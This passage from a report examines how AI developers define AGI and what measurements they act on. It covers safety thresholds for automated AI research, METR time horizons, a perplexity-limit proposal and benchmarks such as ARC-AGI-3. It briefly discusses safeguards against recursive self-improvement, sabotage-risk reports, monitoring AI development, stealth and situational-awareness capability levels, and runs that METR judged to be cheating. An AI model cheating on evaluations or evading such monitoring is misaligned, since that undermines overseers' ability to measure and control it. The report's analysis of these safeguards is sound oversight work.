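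LeCun answered by calculating that the share of possible tasks any brain could perform is almost exactly zero. Suppose an eye sends the brain signals along a million nerve fibres, each either on or off, and the brain has to give a yes-or-no answer to each pattern. Each way of assigning the answers is a different task. Three fibres would give 2³ = 8 patterns and 2⁸ = 256 tasks. A million fibres give about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ patterns, and the number of tasks is 2 to the power of that number. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. If it takes 32 bits to describe each one, a complete wiring plan takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there are at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different brains, far fewer than the number of tasks.

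The arithmetic is right, but it may prove less than LeCun wants. Nearly all of those tasks are arbitrary tables in which one answer doesn't help predict the next, and no machine of realistic size could learn them either. The tasks people care about have patterns, and humans can do an unusually wide range of them. LeCun's reply to the appeal to "in principle" is stronger. He argues that an unaided person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any calculation but would be useless at most of them in practice, and that we should judge an intelligent system by what it can do with limited resources.

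LeCun himself thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. It matters little for an operational definition, which can list the tasks without calling them general. It matters more for a developer that uses "general" instead of a list, because matching humans would then mean being good at whatever humans are good at, and someone would still have to work out what those things are.

### Musk and xAI

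When Musk announced xAI in July 2023, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. He hoped that an AI with this aim would want to preserve humanity, reasoning that people are more interesting than empty rock. The goal has no defined endpoint, since nobody knows what a complete understanding would contain.

Musk's forecasts are more specific. On 8 April 2024 he said that if AGI meant being smarter than the smartest human, it would probably arrive the following year, or within two years. Less than six weeks earlier, he had asked a court in his lawsuit to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI. The two statements are consistent only if he was using different definitions, and he benefited from using the less demanding one in the lawsuit.

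Elon Musk's 2024 forecast of smarter-than-human AI within two years expired in April 2026, by which time he had already moved the date. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of that year or the next, and smarter than all of humanity collectively by about 2030 or 2031. He had also put the chance that a planned model, Grok 5, would achieve AGI at 10% and rising. It is hard to say whether the 2024 forecast was wrong, because Musk did not specify the tasks at which AI had to be smarter. By 2026, AI could prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, which would be enough on some readings of "smarter".

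### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek's slogan is about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years, and that even people inside the company did not agree on a roadmap. DeepSeek was betting on mathematics and code, on models that handle several kinds of input, and on language. Liang called mathematics and code a natural testing ground because, as in Go, a program can check the results and a system might learn from its own attempts. These are reasons to expect progress in those subjects, but Liang did not say what result in them would amount to AGI.

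Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has said the most about stages. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was now certain and only a beginning. He described it as a system with general human cognitive abilities that would free people from 80% of their daily work. This is one of the few numbers any developer has attached to AGI, but Wu did not say whether it was a share of hours, tasks or wages. He said the final goal was artificial superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses humans in every area. Baidu's chief executive has predicted that AGI is more than 10 years away, according to Lockwood.

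Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has long described its aim as making machines think like humans. That aim concerns how a system works, which Google DeepMind's researchers deliberately left out of their levels of AGI. A program that reached correct answers by a method entirely unlike human thinking would not meet Zhipu's aim, however useful it was.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, says it is seeking the best way to convert energy into intelligence. This sounds like a ratio of intelligence to energy. Energy is easy to measure, but measuring intelligence requires a unit of the kind Legg and Hutter tried to define in 2007. A company could also keep improving the ratio indefinitely without reaching any particular level of intelligence.

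The table applies the five parts of an operational definition to each developer's stated goal. A dash marks a part that the developer has not specified.

| Developer and goal | Tasks | Human baseline | Threshold | Conditions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Most relevant fields, and all remote work | Nobel Prize winners, and the most capable humans | Better than the baseline, with no score | Weeks of autonomy, speed and copies, but not cost or reliability | — |
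| Anthropic: "advanced AI" (legal purpose) | — | — | — | — | — |
| Microsoft: humanist superintelligence | Particular problems, such as diagnosis | Experts, in medicine | Expert level in medicine, with no score | Human control and limited autonomy | — |
| Meta: personal superintelligence | Users' own goals | — | Surpasses human intelligence "in every way" | Directed by the user | — |
| xAI: AGI, in Musk's forecasts | — | The smartest human | Smarter, with no score | — | — |
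| DeepSeek: AGI | — | — | — | — | — |
| Alibaba: AGI, then superintelligence | Daily work | — | 80% of the work, for AGI | — | — |
| Zhipu: machines that think like humans | — | Humans in general | — | — | — |
| Moonshot: energy into intelligence | — | — | — | Energy used | — |

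## Which measurements do developers act on?

These goals do not commit the companies to any particular action, apart from OpenAI's old promise to assist a rival that got close to AGI. The companies' commitments are in their safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of a specified dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Most thresholds cover a single kind of harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The thresholds for automated AI research come closest to AGI, because a system that could do an AI laboratory's work could help to build its own successors. They are still much narrower than AGI, because a system could meet them and be useless at nursing or running a law office.

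### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company will consider its threshold for automated research met in either of two situations:

- **Substitution.** Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
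- **Acceleration.** AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI helped much, or Anthropic expects them to. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

The substitution test is a more complete operational definition than any company's account of AGI. It specifies the work, the people to compare with and a limit on cost, but not an evaluation. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether the test is met, so its staff rely on whatever evidence they find persuasive at the time.

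Progress is "twice as fast" when two normal years of progress happen in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At twice the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to double the rate, because, as Anthropic points out, twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

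Anthropic changed the wording of this threshold three times in 2026. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown, because the overall rate of progress has not risen and might never do so. For example, if progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI tools and the tools keep it at ninefold, AI has doubled the rate of progress, but this would not count. The company wants to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

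In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that its precautions did not depend entirely on those judgments.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve it.

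Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans to pursue unusually ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for problems, and test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. If a model has crossed the threshold and the public version of its risk report omits important information, Anthropic must also get an outside review of the report. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, mainly if it has a clear lead over its competitors or if they all have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

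This is weaker than the original commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's reason for the change is that if only careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections set the pace. That may well be true, but the change makes the consequences of crossing the threshold depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals.

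### Crossing it in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

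Anthropic's strictest requirements apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that it concludes have crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold because of models that do not exist yet, it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. Anthropic's promise to delay development when it is in the lead also covers models that it will "imminently" develop, so the promise's scope depends heavily on how soon the company expects them.

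The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had access to a large amount of internal information. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a benchmark measure, AECI, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which leaves open whether Anthropic's pace had doubled.

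Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including one that Anthropic might not have liked. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

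METR (2026) was more doubtful about substitution. It found that Mythos 5.2 improved substantially on Fable 5.1 in tasks with checkable results, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic may therefore have met one half of its definition but still be some way from meeting the other.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He presented these steps as voluntary, and none of them required anyone to decide whether Anthropic had built "powerful AI".

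### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. As evidence of that, OpenAI would accept either an agent that is a superhuman research scientist or generational model improvements that take a fifth as long as they did in 2024, sustained for several months.

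A company progressing three times as fast as before would cross Anthropic's acceleration threshold but not OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold speed-up. A company might reach OpenAI's "High" level much earlier than either, but that level is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the company with 2024 methods and an extra engineer for everyone.

OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are enough, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, but Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety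 rules.

The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defined what makes a research scientist "superhuman", or which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. It also finds that in GPT-5.5's safety documentation, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator, while biology and cybersecurity each had at least two. OpenAI has since announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, who work inside the company within an agreed scope.

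The framework does affect decisions in areas where harm is easier to demonstrate. After releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its next frontier model. This is a cautious standard because the company acts before it has proof. Nobody has proposed applying this standard to AGI, and it would be an odd fit because achieving AGI is the company's mission.

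Google DeepMind's equivalent is the *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1. It sets "critical capability levels", including some for machine-learning research. In the 2025 edition, a model reached one of the research levels if it could fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reached another if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The first level is a little easier to test than a criterion covering Anthropic's entire research staff, because evaluators could assess one team's work at a time. The second has no numerical threshold for "substantially".

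When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable, before releasing the model. Google DeepMind (2025) extended this to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities, which matters because a laboratory could automate its own research without releasing anything. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in some areas, including one for stealth and a model's awareness of its situation. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the new version better overall but still reliant on the company's own judgment.

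| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | All its research scientists and engineers, within five times the cost | A superhuman research scientist (Critical) | Any AI research team at Google, at similar cost |
| Speeding up progress | Twice as fast, observed or expected | Five times as fast for several months (Critical) | Substantially faster |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
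| What follows | Security and monitoring work, outside review in some cases, delay in some cases | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Review of a safety case before release or large internal use |

### METR's time horizon

Deciding whether AI could replace a research team requires evidence about long tasks, and most benchmark questions are short. Anthropic's early policy addressed this by testing models on tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* turns the same idea into a scale. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

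METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, METR records 4 hours. It estimates the length of tasks that lack reliable timings.

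METR then gives the model a harness and runs it six times on each task. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

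Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for the best public models in February and March 2026: a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. If both figures lie on one curve, *k* is about two-thirds. Such a model would have a 20% chance of completing a task that takes a person 96 hours, and its 99% horizon would be about 44 seconds. The 44 seconds is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would need many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on a few broken ones. But an employer who needs reliable work should care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon.

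The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on each one can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

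Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours, she predicted that horizons would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The estimate was uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The likely range ran from 5.3 hours, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, to 66 hours.

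METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. It also judged that companies' internal models had probably reached 16 hours or more by March, so the measurements were becoming unreliable for the models that mattered most to safety decisions. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of those runs illegitimate.

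*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this is evidence against full substitution even if models can do almost any well-specified programming task.

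### How far to trust a time horizon

Some of the uncertainty comes from the human timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A safety rule that took effect at exactly 20 hours would therefore be sensitive to these errors, while one based on whether growth had sped up would be more reliable. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

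Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not be equally difficult to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for developers than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's scale shows both as a tenfold gain.

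The biggest doubt about METR's time horizons is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and software can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and it has found that models do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

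Naam used estimates derived from other benchmark scores, not METR's direct measurements, so some of that gap may come from the conversion. But METR's own warnings give reason to expect a large gap. The time horizon can still be useful, but because of the gap, "a 12-hour horizon" should not be taken to mean that a model can do a day and a half of an employee's work.

### The work that Claude leads

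Anthropic has tried to measure real work directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Leading is a stricter standard than contributing, since a model can write most of the code for a project that a person planned and directed.

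Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is probably the only practical way to assess so much activity every month. Because it applied the same method throughout, the trend in the ratings is more informative than their level. But a model may miss the contribution of a researcher who suggested the crucial idea in an unrecorded conversation, and it may share the blind spots of the model it is rating. Changing the rating model could also change the results, even if the work stayed the same. Outside researchers could check for these problems by rating a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings.

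The 26% of work that Claude leads gives only a rough estimate of the speed-up. If that share took no human time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the same work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. On the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the pace. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps on projects led by people, or smaller, because people spend time supervising and Claude may lead the less important projects. The estimate is therefore compatible with METR's finding of a rough doubling but doesn't confirm it.

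The growth in Claude's share is harder to dismiss. Even if the raters reported twice the true share, it would still have risen from almost nothing to 13% in six months, unless their ratings became more generous during that time.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from Pachocki.

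Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

*N* is the number of pieces in the text, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to each piece that came next. If a text has four pieces with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. The average of these, 1.15, is the loss. The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, which is equivalent to choosing among 3.2 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

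A limit on perplexity is attractive as a basis for an agreement because it would leave much less to argue about than one based on "AGI". Perplexity is calculated from loss, which developers already measure throughout training. Loss usually falls smoothly as they use more compute, in line with scaling laws. A regulator could test every company's models on the same secret text and get a number for each, without deciding which jobs count or recruiting a panel of Nobel laureates.

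But perplexity doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people, because someone can be a brilliant chemist and still be poor at guessing the next word of a stranger's email. Developers would therefore have to connect each perplexity value to actual abilities, and it is uncertain how well anyone can predict a model's abilities from its loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

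Perplexity misses many improvements in what a system can do. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems, can make the model far better at mathematics or programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A better harness can also improve the system's performance without changing the model's perplexity.

Even when developers report honestly, their models' perplexities are directly comparable only if they are measured over the same unit of text. Suppose two models each have a loss of 1 bit per character, but one splits text into pieces of four characters and the other into pieces of five. Their losses per piece are 4 and 5 bits, so their perplexities are 16 and 32, although they predict the text equally well. Measuring per character would fix this. It would be harder to stop a developer from training on text similar to the test,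 or from deliberately making a model worse at prediction while preserving its useful skills.

Kaplan's objection about incentives seems the most serious. If a treaty limited how well models could predict text, as measured by perplexity, a developer that wanted to keep improving would put its effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover. Models could become more dangerous while staying within the limit, and perplexity would become less informative as people came to rely on it. This objection is weaker if perplexity is only one of several limits. A model that predicts text much better than its predecessors is probably more capable in other ways, so a fall in perplexity could still be a good reason to test a model more thoroughly.

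### Compute and revenue in law

US state laws also do not use the term AGI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on compute and the same revenue threshold. Regulators can check compute and revenue from company records, but neither measures what a model can do.

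In his reply to OpenAI, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed this to better algorithms, which he said had contributed more than extra compute to recent progress. If he counted training operations the way California does, those models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. The law would still cover Anthropic as a company if it had trained even one model above that threshold.

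## Do independent tests show that AGI has been reached?

Independent tests have not shown that any AI system is AGI, though they show that the best systems of late 2026 beat people at some broad and difficult tasks. GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because Brockman linked it to the start of an "AGI era" and an outside evaluator published results for it on the day of its release. Astra did better than ordinary people at solving unfamiliar puzzles, but its score depended heavily on the software around the model, and the results cover only a small part of what most definitions of AGI require.

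### Ten abilities from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure AGI with a single score. They define AGI as AI that matches or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising claims about AI.

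Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their list of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and looking for results that rise and fall together. For example, if people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, both tests probably measure the same ability. Hendrycks and colleagues made each of the ten abilities worth 10% of the total score and set AGI at 100%.

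| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, grammar | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, understanding what others think | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
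| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reaction time, reading speed, moving a mouse pointer | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

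GPT-5 scored highest on abilities that a model can learn from text. It scored zero on storing new memories, which includes remembering a user's correction and applying it later without a reminder.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills and specialised job skills out of their score, and they don't offer it as a prediction of how much work AI will automate. They specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can assess a model by hand or add better tests as they appear. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but two assessors could give the same model different scores.

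### What does 57% mean?

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because full marks in mathematics can then make up for having no long-term memory, even though mathematical skill cannot substitute for memory.

One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a zero, both would score 0%, which hides a lot of progress. If GPT-5 then got one mark out of ten for memory storage, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%, while its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 58%. The geometric mean penalises gaps, but it depends too much on whether the worst score is exactly zero.

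The score also depends on how the abilities are grouped. Three of the ten concern memory. If they counted as one ability, and the resulting eight had equal weights, GPT-5 would score 65%. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted as one instead, it would score 47%. Neither grouping is obviously wrong, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI.

These objections affect only partial scores, because a system with full marks in everything gets 100% under any weighting. But the 100% mark is also flawed, because a deaf adult would miss it by losing marks for auditory processing, despite being as generally intelligent as anyone else.

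Astra has no official score. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Earlier in 2026, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5 in a good harness, especially on memory, but highly doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to benchmark.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize tests how efficiently a system learns, not how much it already knows. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to learn anything people can learn, with no more effort than they need.

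ARC-AGI-3 consists of small visual games without instructions. *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent built for this kind of problem, describes each game as a 64 × 64 grid. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by taking actions and seeing what changes. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations, and 55 private ones for competitions.

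To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. This standard is slightly stricter than the typical person's performance, because it excludes everyone who failed the level.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scores each completed level by squaring the ratio of human actions, *h*, to the system's actions, *a*, with a maximum of 115%:

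$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything until something works. Later levels count more toward a game's total score.

A system could therefore score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by completing fewer levels more efficiently, so the score is not the percentage of games it solved. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so Astra probably lost most of its points on levels it did not complete.

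Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Astra came less than two months later.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes from one request to the next. In the "provider adapter" harness, OpenAI's software keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the context window.

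| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Without the adapter, Astra scored twice as high with no hidden reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model that uses hidden reasoning loses more information between requests than one that has to write its reasoning in its notes.

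OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, prominently reported the 99.9% figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the score was 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. But its headline overstates the harness's contribution. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score, though from a low level. The same features helped Astra reach nearly 100%, so most of the difference between Sol's tripled score and Astra's must come from the model.

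The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models because it tests them all under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier and did not have to rely on notes.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games, but it acknowledged that Astra had surpassed them.

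People still cost much less than Astra. ARC Prize paid participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. If Astra's best run covered all 55 semi-private games, it cost about $342 per game, or roughly 20 times as much. Astra meets ARC Prize's definition, which requires human efficiency, if efficiency is measured in actions, but not if it is measured in money.

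The choice of harness can also change which model scores highest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from December. In the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, ahead of the 97.72% that ARC Prize's results page lists for Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

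A harness can make an even larger difference to an older model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5, which had scored 30.16%, reached 99.95% with the company's software. This is weaker evidence because Strands Agents tested its own software. The two scores are also comparable only if the games were equally hard.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, before it saw Astra's result, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games in the test have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much real work starts with deciding what the goal should be. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and to focus it on inventing new ideas.

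### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests how often models fail at things people find easy, whereas most benchmarks measure the hardest problems a model can solve. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote its 544 questions, starting from ones that at least one model had already got wrong.

The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then gave credit for a question only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try. The average for those five models fell to 86%.

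This rule is much stricter than the one in many benchmarks, which count a problem as solved if the model succeeds at least once in several tries. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try. Its chance of being right at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, but its chance of being right all five times is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The 99.97% figure matters more to a mathematician who can check a proof and discard the failures, while the 33% figure matters more to a company that lets a system pay invoices unattended.

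Errors also add up over long jobs. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete 50 independent steps without a mistake only 22% of the time. This figure is too pessimistic as a forecast, because real systems can correct some of their mistakes, but it shows why a small error rate matters for autonomy. When Astra launched, Fried cautioned that nobody yet knew how well it could do advanced real-world work without critical errors.

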